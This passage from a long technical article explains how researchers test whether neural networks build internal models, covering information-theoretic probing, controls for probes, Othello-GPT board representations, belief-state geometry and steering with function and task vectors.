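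A tester can also condition on less text, such as the current message alone. Suppose a user mentions in her first message that she is a nurse, and in her fifth she asks, "How much can I give him?" If half the people who send that fifth message have medical training, it leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about whether she does. If an ideal reader could use the earlier messages to identify training correctly for 90% of each group, R given the fifth message alone is 0.531 bits. This measures the chatbot's memory of the conversation. But an untrained network would score the same, because the earlier messages are part of its input too, so the result shows only that the conversation reached the network.

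### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from an army that intercepts encrypted messages. The messages carry full information about the enemy's plans, and without the key they are useless. Xu and colleagues therefore measure only what a predictor of limited power can extract. The tester picks a family V of predictors, such as all linear ones. The uncertainty about a fact Y given an input X is then the lowest average penalty that any predictor in the family can achieve, where the penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer. With H_V for this uncertainty, usable information is

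I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, this equals ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, computation can create usable information, as decrypting a message does. For the two nodes that match when a block is large, a linear predictor extracts 0 bits, while a small neural network could extract the full bit.

The tester trains a probe and measures its average penalty on test data. Suppose half of a chatbot's users have medical training, so knowing whether a user has it is worth 1 bit. A linear probe on the activations has an average penalty of 0.40 bits, which leaves 0.60 usable bits. The tester then trains the same kind of predictor on the raw input. Its penalty is 0.45 bits, which leaves 0.55 usable bits, so the network's processing has made only 0.05 more bits usable. This raises the probability typically assigned to the right answer from 73% to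 76%. Reporting only the 0.60 bits would credit the network with information that was already accessible in the user's wording.

The subtraction can also understate what the activations add. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that the activations and the input may reveal different parts of the fact. They train one probe on both together and subtract the score for the input alone. If the combined probe also gets 0.60 bits, the activations add only 0.05 to the input. If it gets 0.90, they add 0.35, and the simple subtraction misses most of that. This is the closest practical counterpart to R for a language model, because it conditions on the text, but it counts only the information that the chosen predictor can extract from the text.

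Hewitt and colleagues tried both methods on ELMo, an older language model with a bottom layer that treats each word in isolation and two layers above it that use context. They measured how much information the layers held about parts of speech. By simple subtraction, the first context layer had 0.20 bits more than the bottom layer and the second had 0.16, so some information seemed to be lost between the two. With the combined probe, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. The drop was smaller because the bottom layer already supplied much of the lost information.

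A positive average can also hide failures on individual users. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of usable information that applies to single cases and can be negative. If a probe gives only a 20% probability to the right answer about one user, it scores 1 − 2.32 = −1.32 bits for that user, which is worse than ignoring the activations and guessing at 50%. The average can be positive even when many users have negative scores, and a chatbot with a bad user model would serve those users worst.

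The result also depends on the family of probes, and researchers disagree about which to use. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex, because every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information and the most accurate one comes closest. That is right if the goal is to estimate mutual information. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the fact, which suits a test for internal models better. The network can use the fact only if its later layers can extract it, so a probe much more powerful than those layers may find information that the network can't use. Scores are comparable only within the same family.

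### Count the effort as well

Usable information measures how well the best predictor in a family performs, but not how hard that predictor is to find. A representation is more convincing if a probe can learn from it with 100 examples than if the probe needs 100,000. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine accuracy and effort in one number. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the correct labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice has to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible, and this number of bits is the *description length*.

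In the version that is easier to run, the *online code*, she sends the labels in blocks. The first block costs the full price because neither of them has learned anything. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. Here is an invented example with 1,000 users and a one-bit fact:

| Labels sent | Bits per label, from activations | Bits per label, from raw text |
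|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Next 100 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Next 200 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Last 600 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| **Total bits** | **570** | **810** |

Even if the probe on the raw text became just as accurate after another few thousand users, the code based on the activations would still be shorter, because the probe on the activations learned the pattern from fewer users. In an alternative, the *variational code*, Alice sends the probe's weights along with the labels, so a more complicated probe makes the message longer.

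Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo with real parts of speech and with a control task in which every word had a random tag. A probe can pass the control task only by memorising each word's tag. On ELMo's bottom layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, at 96.3% against 93.7% for the real ones. The online code gave the opposite result, with 302,000 bits for the random tags and 173,000 for the real ones. When they varied the probe's size and depth, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten settings, while description length was shorter for the real ones in all ten.

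The method also separates trained networks from random ones, which mutual information can't do. Voita and Titov replaced the weights above ELMo's bottom layer with random numbers. The probe's accuracy at identifying parts of speech from the first context layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192,000 bits to 294,000. The tester still has to choose a type of probe, and code lengths are comparable only for the same set of labels.

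### Too few samples, too many dimensions

Small samples distort all these estimates. The simplest way to estimate mutual information is to count how often each combination of values occurs. On average, this gives too high a figure because chance differences between groups look like information. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) simulates a system whose responses carry 0 bits about the stimulus. Across 5,000 simulations of 40 trials each, the average estimate was above zero.

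For a fact with r possible values, an internal state with s possible values and n samples, *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) derives the main part of the error. In bits, it is

bias ≈ (r − 1)(s − 1) / (2n ln 2).

A language model can have thousands of activations for every word, but even three can badly bias the estimate. Suppose a tester has 1,000 users, a yes-or-no fact about each, and activations that carry no information about that fact. If the tester divides one activation into ten levels, the bias is 0.0065 bits, which hardly matters. Two activations have 100 combinations of levels, and the bias is 0.07 bits. Three have 1,000 combinations, or one user per combination on average. The bias formula no longer holds there, but a direct calculation gives an estimate of about 0.6 bits, all of it spurious.

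R is more vulnerable to bias than plain mutual information because the tester has to estimate it separately for each sensor reading. The block-catching task has eight possible readings, so the bias is eight times as large, and the single activation appears to carry 0.05 bits.

The tester can subtract the bias given by the formula if n is large compared with the number of combinations. Otherwise, the tester can repeatedly shuffle the facts among the users and redo the estimate. The average over many shuffles is roughly the estimate to expect from an internal state that carries no information about the facts. In a world as small as the block-catching one, the tester can avoid the bias by recording a deterministic agent in every possible situation.

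Probes scored on new data tend to underestimate how much information the activations carry, because a probe with too few training examples misses information that is there. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's activations with fastText, which assigns each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of context. BERT's activations identify the word, so they must carry at least as much information about its part of speech as fastText's numbers do. But the estimate for BERT was 0.13 bits lower in Turkish, and it was higher than fastText's in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the limited training data. A low score from a probe trained on a few hundred users is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. Simple families of predictors need fewer examples, and Xu and colleagues prove limits on the error that tighten as the sample grows.

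Detecting the 0.05-bit difference in the medical-training example would require a fairly large test. Suppose the difference between the two probes' penalties varies from user to user with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. With 100 test users, the standard error is 0.05 bits, as large as the effect. With 1,600 users, it falls to 0.0125 bits, and the tester can be fairly confident that the difference isn't zero, at least for those two trained probes. Training both probes again from different random starting weights would show how much the difference depends on chance in training.

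## Read the state of the environment from the activations

To find out whether a network models its environment, a tester can train a probe to read a fact about that environment from the activations. Board games suit this test because a short program can compute the true position after every move.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a network called *Othello-GPT* to predict the next move in games of Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Four squares are filled at the start, so the researchers gave each of the other 60 a code and wrote each game as a list of codes. The training data contained only these lists, with no picture of the board,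 no rules and no information about which squares were neighbours.

They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on a much smaller set of championship games. On new games, the top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time for the first version and 5.17% for the second, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, they trained another version on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. It predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen. Memorisation can't explain that result, but a collection of shallow rules might.

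### The probing procedure

1. Choose a fact whose correct value is known for every input. For Othello-GPT, this is the content of one square: black, white or empty.
2. Run the frozen network on many inputs and record its activations, along with the layer and the place in the input they come from. Li, Hopkins and colleagues recorded the 512 activations that each layer produced at the latest move.
3. Split the data into training and test sets by whole game, or by whole conversation for a chatbot. Set aside a third part for choosing the layer and the size of the probe, because picking the best of many probes on the test data inflates the score.
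4. Train the probe, starting with a linear one. For Othello-GPT this means a separate probe for every square and layer.
5. Score the probe on the test set and compare the result with several controls.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues split individual positions at random, contrary to step 3, so they could train a probe on one position and test it on the next position from the same game, where most squares were unchanged. This probably mattered little, since later researchers tested probes on separate games and got better results.

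The lowest error rates across layers were as follows. The nonlinear probe is a small network with one hidden layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

### What each control catches

An error rate of 20% is less impressive when compared with guessing. Squares were empty in 53% of cases, so a probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. A guesser that learned what each square most often holds at each stage of the game could be wrong about 38% of the time, without any other information about the game in progress. Comparing a probe with this second baseline helps show whether it has learned only what a typical game looks like.

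Probing an *untrained network* shows how much information the activations carry before the network has learned anything. Random weights scramble the list of moves but don't erase it, so a probe can still recover part of the board. This is why probes on the untrained Othello-GPT were right about three-quarters of the time. Only the improvement from there to 98.3% can be attributed to training.

Training the same probe on the raw input shows which facts it can read without the network's activations. A square is filled if it started filled or its code appears in the list of moves, so a linear probe can tell filled squares from empty ones using the input alone. Colour is harder to read because a disc can change colour many times after a player places it.

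*Shuffled labels* catch mistakes in the procedure. The tester pairs the activations from each game with the board from another game and trains the probe again. The probe should now do no better than guessing on test data. If it does better, test examples have probably leaked into the training set. If the tester swaps boards only between games at the same move number, the probe can still learn the typical board for that stage, which it can't do if boards are swapped freely.

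Shuffling leaves nothing to learn, so it can't detect a probe powerful enough to learn the task by itself. *Control tasks* with random tags, like the one Voita and Titov used on ELMo, can detect such a probe. For Othello-GPT, the tester could give each of the 60 playable squares a random tag and train the probe to predict the tag of the latest move. Hewitt and Liang, who proposed control tasks in 2019, subtract accuracy on the control task from accuracy on the real one and call the difference *selectivity*. The probe on ELMo's bottom layer has a selectivity of −2.6 points, so its high accuracy on real parts of speech is weak evidence by itself.

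Testing a probe on *inputs of a new kind* can reveal that it reads something merely correlated with the chosen fact. A probe trained on random games might rely on patterns that disappear in expert play, so the tester could try it on championship games. If accuracy falls, the probe or the network may be at fault. Training a fresh probe on the new games helps show which. If the fresh probe works, the network still carries the fact but encodes it differently.

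### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes on Othello-GPT did so badly that Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been looking for the wrong fact. Instead of black and white, they asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). They tested on 1,000 separate games, and the best results were:

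| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% |

Suppose one activation is +1 when the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. Then +1 means black on black's turns and white on white's turns. Over a whole game, the activation is roughly uncorrelated with the disc's colour, even though the activation and whose turn it is together determine the colour exactly. A nonlinear probe can combine the two to recover the colour, but a linear probe can't because it can only add them.

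This also explains the linear black-or-white probe's 75% accuracy. A probe that identified the filled squares but assigned their colours at random would get all the empty squares right and about half of the filled ones, for a total of 53% + 23.5% = 76.5%. So the linear probe found little that couldn't be read directly from the list of moves.

Nanda and colleagues report that a linear probe on an untrained network was only about 35% accurate. That is a poor baseline, since always predicting "empty" would do better. But 99.6% is a large improvement even over the 62% from guessing each square's usual content. The probe itself is also less likely to explain this result than the earlier one, because a linear probe can compute so little on its own.

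Both groups edited the network's representation of the board to check whether the network used it. Li, Hopkins and colleagues picked a square and changed the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output for that square changed to a different colour. They had to repeat the edit in several successive layers, because later layers partly restored the original board. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing legal move and each included illegal move as an error. Over 1,000 cases, the average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. They also tested 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, so the network can't have memorised what to do on them. The average there was 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it.

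With the linear probe, editing the board state only requires adding a vector to the activations. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for a square at each layer, which changed an opponent's disc to the player's own and left 0.10 errors on average. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc, with 0.02 errors. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) rebuilt the linear probes and also reports near-perfect edits.

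### One board model or many local rules

The edits show that the predictions depend on the represented board, but they may depend on other things too. If the network always worked out the board first and then the legal moves, the full board should be correct in an earlier layer than the moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found that the moves were correct in an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common as the game went on. They suggest that the network has simpler ways to find legal moves when few squares are empty, such as checking whether an empty square has the player's discs around it. Editing the represented board late in the game still worked, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use both the board and these shortcuts.

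The network also seems to work out the board piecemeal. In 2024, researchers tracing individual neurons found one that marked B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 were already filled. This neuron didn't apply the same rule to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The rule was sometimes wrong, but later layers usually corrected the result. The researchers' best guess was that the network computes the board from many such rules, though they couldn't rule out that it also contains a more compact method.

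A person would track the game by updating the board after each move. Othello-GPT can't do this for a whole game because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. It has to compute the current colour of every square largely in parallel, and local rules may be a reasonable way to do so.

The rule about A4 helps produce an internal state that represents the board and that the predictions depend on. By the definition used here, the rule is therefore part of how the network maintains an internal model, though some people take these findings to mean that Othello-GPT has only heuristics and no world model. The late-game shortcuts are better examples of heuristics, since they seem to predict legal moves without using the full board. The local rules do cast doubt on how far the model would generalise. Unlike a compact rule for flipping discs, which would work everywhere, a collection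 of local rules can have gaps wherever training provided few examples.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) looked for evidence of a board model without relying on probes. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on the same kinds of games. With the full set of random games, every model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to predict two moves in a row. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the models worse at Othello.

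They then ran pairs of models on the same games and looked for a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. The idea is that the activations of different networks would match after this mapping if the networks had all learned the same board. The similarity after mapping was between 69% and 97%, which is lower than the "up to 99%" accuracy claimed in the abstract.

The networks might agree for other reasons. Two networks that both represented the move number and the latest move would also look similar, and Yuan and Søgaard didn't test whether the activations identify the content of each square. They also compared versions trained on only 20,000 games. Most of those versions predicted illegal moves more than a quarter of the time on random games, so they can't all have shared an accurate representation of the board. The study is good evidence that many kinds of network can learn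 to play legally, but it adds little to the earlier evidence about what they represent.

In a few example positions, Yuan and Søgaard also found that the square a model represented most similarly to its predicted move was next to that move on the board. They conclude that the models capture the spatial relationships between squares. But neighbouring squares tend to become playable in similar situations, so a model might represent them similarly just from learning which moves occur together.

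### Maps inside language models

The same problem arises with maps of the real world. In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark reported that language models contain linear representations of geography. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doubt that these representations are a learned world model, because word counts already contain a rough map. They point to GloVe, a 2014 method that turns counts of which words appear together into a list of numbers for each word. In lists of this kind, a single direction can link countries to their capitals. This does not seem to require sophisticated processing, since the GloVe report also tried plain linear projections of the counts, and these came remarkably close to the final method.

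Counts of which words appear together could contain a map. Writers mention Lyon with Grenoble more often than with Gdańsk, so places that appear near similar words in text are often geographically close.

However, a prompt containing "Lyon" includes none of these word counts. They summarise millions of pages of training text, so a network that places Lyon correctly must have learned something from those pages. A linear probe on the name alone could memorise the cities in its training set but would have no basis for placing a new one. The network therefore passes the raw-input control if "raw input" means the prompt. The dispute is about whether the network has learned anything beyond which words go together, and a probe trained on the word counts is the control for that.

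Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tester predicts the locations of cities left out of the probes' training data. Guessing the middle of the map gives a typical error of 3,000 km. A probe on the word counts reduces the error to 600 km, and a probe on the network's activations reduces it to 400 km. The word counts therefore account for 2,400 of the 2,600 km of improvement, and only the remaining 200 km could be due to anything more sophisticated.

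The tester should also hold out whole countries instead of scattered cities. If the training set includes Paris, Lyon and Nice, a probe can place Toulouse fairly well just by detecting that it is French. Placing cities in a country with no training examples requires the activations to encode how countries are arranged. A good score on those cities would be much stronger evidence of a map, but the tester would still need interventions to find out whether the network uses it.

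### Choose a state that the task might not need

A probe may fail because the tester has asked for more than the network needs. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, gave language models a text description of several containers in a row, the objects in each, and the arrangement they should end up in. The model had to list the actions that would get there, such as moving left or grabbing a key. The researchers distinguished the full state of this small world from three simplified versions:

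- one that keeps everything needed to predict what each action would do to the world
- one that keeps only how good each action would be for reaching the goal
- one that keeps only the best next action.

After fine-tuning (further training on this task), the model Mistral reached the goal 92% of the time. Li, Cao and Cheung then probed its activations at the last word before it answered. They report a *recovery rate*, which is 0% for guessing each answer at random in proportion to how often it occurs and 100% for a perfect probe.

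| Fact | What it is needed for | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent is | Predicting the world; judging actions | 98.9% |
| Which objects are in the agent's container | Judging actions | 95.4% |
| Where the next object to handle is | Best next action | 92.0% |
| Which containers to visit, in order | Judging actions | 59.5% |
| What each container is called | Neither | 17.6% |
| Which objects each container holds | Predicting the world | 8.6% |

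How well Mistral seems to track its environment depends on which feature you probe for. Probes recovered the agent's location almost perfectly but rarely recovered the contents of every container. Fine-tuning raised the recovery rate for the next object's location from 46% to 92%, while the rate for container contents stayed at around 8%.

Another experiment added object painting to the task, so that colour mattered. The recovery rate for whether a nearby object still lacked a given colour rose from 0% to 37.7%, while the rate for the object's colour itself stayed below 2%. This supports the paper's view that training mainly strengthens the information the task needs.

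They also say the models discard the rest, which overstates their result. When they probed another fine-tuned model, Llama 2, at the words in the prompt where the objects appeared, the recovery rate for the containers' current contents was 95.7%. The information was still in the network at other words, and a language model can use the activations for earlier words when it chooses the next one. A tester who gets a negative result at one word should therefore try others before concluding that the fact is missing.

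Finding the full board in Othello-GPT doesn't show that networks learn more about the world than they need, because a network may need the colour of almost any square at some point to predict legal moves for the rest of the game. Li, Cao and Cheung also argue that Othello can't show whether a network has built a general world model or only what its task requires, but their reason is that the legal moves alone reveal most of the board. This isn't true of every position. When one empty square is left, there are only two possible sets of legal moves and an enormous number of possible boards.

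A tester can get around this by listing what the task requires before training any probes, then including a probe for at least one fact it doesn't require. The same applies to probes for facts about users. A chatbot that adapts its wording might only need to represent "use short words", so a probe for the user's years of schooling could fail even though the chatbot adapts to the user.

### When theory predicts the whole shape

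In Othello, the list of moves determines the board exactly. In many other environments, an observer can never be sure of the state, so the best possible predictor has to track probabilities. A *belief state* is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states after seeing the inputs so far.

Suppose a machine has two hidden states, A and B, and prints a 1 or a 0 at each step. It prints a 1 with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.2 in state B. After each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.8 and otherwise switches. An observer initially assigns probability 0.5 to each state, then sees a 1.

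1. Update on the evidence. The probability that the machine was in A is 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.818.
2. Allow for a possible switch. The probability that it is in A now is 0.818 × 0.8 + 0.182 × 0.2 = 0.691.

If the next symbol is a 0, the same two steps bring the probability down to 0.331. If the 0 had come first and the 1 second, the probability would be 0.572. A rule that only counted 1s and 0s would give both sequences the same probability, so this difference helps distinguish such a rule from a network that tracks belief states.

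Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write both steps as one formula. For a belief state η and a symbol x,

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**).

Each entry of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of printing x and moving from one given state to another. Multiplying η T⁽ˣ⁾ by **1**, a column of ones, adds up its entries, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to 1. For the machine above, η T⁽¹⁾ is (0.38, 0.17), and dividing by the total, 0.55, gives (0.691, 0.309).

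A belief about two hidden states is a point on a line, and a belief about three is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Shai and colleagues used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits three symbols. The possible beliefs about its state form a fractal inside the triangle, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. This gives the tester a much more detailed prediction to check than the content of a square.

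They trained a network to predict the next symbol from Mess3, then fitted a linear map from the 64 activations at its last layer to the correct belief for each sequence. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal closely, with a mean squared error of 0.0004. They ran several controls:

- They repeated the analysis at different stages of training. The fractal emerged gradually, so neither the network's design nor its random starting weights can account for it.
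- They fitted the map to 20% of the data, and it still reproduced the fractal on the other 80%.
- They shuffled the beliefs among the sequences. The map then sent every point to the centre of the triangle, which shows that a linear map can't produce a fractal from unrelated activations.

These controls don't rule out that the network represented only its next prediction. In Mess3, different beliefs lead to different predictions about the next symbol, and the network has to represent those predictions to predict well. Shai and colleagues therefore tried a second process, which outputs two fair coin flips and then whether they differ. After the first flip, the next symbol is another fair coin flip whatever the first result was, but an observer has to remember that result to predict the third symbol. The two possible first results therefore lead to beliefs that must stay distinct even though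 they give the same prediction for the next symbol.

This process has 36 belief states, and the network's activations distinguish them. The theoretical distances between belief states closely matched the distances in the activations, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect linear match). Distances between next-symbol predictions matched the activation distances much less well, with an R² of 0.31. This is stronger evidence than the fractal that the network represents more than its output.

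The researchers found the belief states for the coin process only after combining the activations from all layers, so a tester who checked one layer at a time would have missed them. A linear map can also miss beliefs that are there. At a 2024 hackathon, one participant set a network's weights by hand so that it solved the coin task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Another participant found the same geometry in recurrent networks, a different design that carries a memory from one step to the next.

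The main limitation is that these processes are small, with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. For ordinary language, nobody can compute the correct beliefs, and there would be far more hidden states than activations, so a network could hold the beliefs only in compressed form. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network updates its beliefs as the formula describes, or whether changing those beliefs changes its predictions. They suggest how the theory might apply to user models. If different kinds of people wrote the training text, a good predictor has to infer from the conversation which kind it is dealing with, and its predictions should improve as it does.

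### Reading the present without predicting the future

A network can represent the current state accurately and still predict incorrectly what happens next. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested this with DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Each of these systems has a separate component that predicts how its internal state will change after each action.

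The researchers recorded an agent's starting state and the actions that followed. They had the system predict its own internal states step by step, then compared these predictions with the internal states it computed from what actually happened. They also trained probes to read physical quantities from the internal states. The probes' errors for positions were mostly between 0% and 7% of the errors with shuffled labels, and their errors for velocities were between 3% and 22%.

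Despite this, the systems' predictions were poor. When they learned the cart task from camera images, all three systems' predictions departed from the true path within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could still earn high rewards with inaccurate predictions. This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because the theorem concerns agents that succeed at many different goals and these two had trained for one task at a time.

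In a separate simulation, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider started with a perfect model of the cart and added noise to its predictions. The probes continued to read the state perfectly while the rewards fell, so no probe of the current state could have detected the fault. Comparing predictions isn't enough by itself either, because a system that represented every situation in the same way would predict its next internal state perfectly but contain no information about the cart.

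## Change the internal state and see whether the output follows

A probe can read a fact that the network never uses, such as the idle copy of the user's medical training in the toy network. A language model's activations can in principle preserve everything in the text, so probes can probably read many facts that the model never uses.

How a tester trains a probe also affects what it reads. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained two probes on the same layers of a model to score its attempts at maths problems. Some failed attempts had become unrecoverable at a particular step, while the model could still have rescued others. Given one of each, the first probe scored the unrecoverable attempt higher 76% of the time, and the second did so 40% of the time. Both orderings could be read from the same layers,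 but the scores can't show which, if either, the model's behaviour depends on.

Changing a model's internal state directly tests whether its output depends on that state, as the edits to Othello-GPT's representation of the board did. A language model's representation of a task such as finding a word's opposite is a good case to study because the right answers are easy to check.

### The causal test in order

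Suppose a tester thinks that a direction *v* in the activations stands for the antonym task.

1. Predict the changed output. Given only the word "big", the altered network should answer "small". The prediction should also cover what stays the same, such as the language of the answer.
2. Alter the activations. At one layer, replace the activations *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. Choose *v*, α and the layer using different prompts from those in the final test.
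3. Repeat the test with random directions of the same length, at the same layer and on the same prompts. Include a direction that stands for some other task.
4. Check outputs that the change shouldn't affect. Prompts that already ask for an opposite should still get one.

In an invented example, a network answers 10 of 200 single-word prompts with the opposite word, and 120 after the tester adds the direction for opposites. The best of 19 random directions gives 16 opposites. A useless direction would have a 1 in 20 chance of beating all 19, so luck is an unlikely explanation. A direction for Spanish translation gives 4 opposites and 90 translations, so the effect depends on which task the direction represents. But if accuracy on prompts that already ask for an opposite falls from 95% to 70%, adding the direction also impairs the network's performance.

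The random directions matter because any large push can change an answer, and some of the new answers will be right. If a network gives a wrong answer from six options, a push that moves it to one of the other five at random will produce the right answer a fifth of the time.

### Vectors that stand for a task

Language models can infer a task from worked examples. Given "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", a model will usually continue with "light". In 2023, two groups independently found that a single vector can replace the examples on many simple tasks. The vector is a list of numbers that a tester can move to another prompt.

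In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) built function vectors from *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one word to another.

1. They ran a model on prompts with antonym examples and averaged each head's output at the last word.
2. They shuffled the answers among the examples, so that there was no task to infer. They then replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured how much more probable the right answer became.
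3. They kept the heads with the largest effects across all tasks, which meant ten heads in GPT-J, a model from 2021. The sum of these heads' averages for antonyms is the antonym *function vector*.
4. They added this vector to the activations at the last word of a prompt without examples.

Across six tasks, accuracy without examples rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the largest Llama 2 model. These figures include only questions that the models answered correctly when given ten examples. Adding the average activations of a whole layer instead raised GPT-J's accuracy to only 9.5%.

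The *task vectors* in Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, are simpler. The researchers copied all of a middle layer's activations at the final arrow of a prompt with examples, then used them to overwrite the activations at the same place in a prompt without examples. The first prompt ended with an unrelated word, so the vector couldn't contain the answer to the second. Across 18 tasks, this preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy the models had with examples.

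They also inserted a vector for one task into a prompt with examples of another. When the examples showed how to pick the last item in a list and the vector represented picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time, so the vector largely overrode the examples.

#### What later work found

Later studies found limits to what such a vector can do. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a model examples of lowercase letters becoming capitals and of capitals becoming lowercase. The model then switched the case of new letters with 100% accuracy. With a task vector instead of examples, its accuracy was 55%, although separate vectors for the two directions had reached 91% and 99%. With the combined task's vector, the model could produce the right letter, but not reliably in the right case.

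Dong and colleagues suggest that a task vector works like one example made by blending all the others. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) supports part of this, finding that function vectors are close to a sum of contributions from each example. In a simplified network, one example can teach only a *rank-one* map W, which sends every input to a multiple of the same vector. If W sends *x* to *y* and *y* back to *x*, then both are multiples of that vector, so *y* = *cx*. Applying W twice multiplies *x* by *c*², which must equal 1, so *y* is either *x* or −*x*. W can therefore copy or negate, but it can't swap arbitrary pairs. In the real model, the vector worked for copying (98%) and fairly well for antonyms (73%). However, the proof doesn't cover real language models, and the model did badly on some two-way tasks even with examples.

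Function vectors also carry information about the format of the prompts they came from. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) steered a Llama model toward the opposite of "salty". An antonym vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector from French prompts mainly raised the probability of the beginnings of French words, and one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Step 4 of the causal test is meant to catch such side effects.

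The researchers then ranked attention heads by how consistently they encoded a concept across formats. The most consistent heads were mostly not the ones with the largest effects on answers. In each of four models, at most four heads were in the top 20 on both measures. Vectors built from the consistent heads raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points regardless of format, although across the experiments their best effects were usually smaller. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) similarly found that prompts with written instructions and prompts with examples produce function vectors through mostly different heads.

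### Readable facts that don't determine the answer

A probe can identify a task from activations that have little effect when copied into another prompt. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found that a linear probe could identify which of 14 tasks a prompt demonstrated, using activations from positions throughout the prompt. But copying activations into a prompt without examples reliably restored the task only when they came from certain positions, chiefly the colon just before an answer. For two tasks that involved counting, even those activations recovered less than half the accuracy the models had with examples.

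The right answer can also be readable from a model's internal state when the model answers wrongly. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tested 16 models on lists of eight made-up pairings, each between a noun and an action. Each list was followed by 64 random tokens (words or pieces of words) and a question about which action went with one of the nouns. The pairings were new each time, so the models couldn't know them from training. Fourteen models made enough errors to analyse. On the questions they got wrong, a linear probe found the right action about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight. When the researchers kept the list fixed and changed only the noun in the question, the probe's answer tended to change to the action paired with the new noun, so the probe was reading the pairing and not just which actions were on the list.

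They then tested the pairing causally, using six pairs per prompt. Whenever the probe and the model disagreed, they pushed the activations toward the probe's answer, without using the correct answer. Accuracy rose by an average of 16.8 percentage points across eight models. Random pushes of the same size corrected between 2% and 18% of wrong answers, no more than chance would explain. However, under the intervention the models kept only 64% to 97% of the answers they had previously got right.

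In a follow-up, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) ran the test on versions of Pythia-1.4B saved at different stages of training. As in the first study, they used a push toward the correct answer as another control.

| Training steps | Wrong answers | Corrected by push toward right answer | Corrected by push toward probe's answer | Corrected by random push |
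|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

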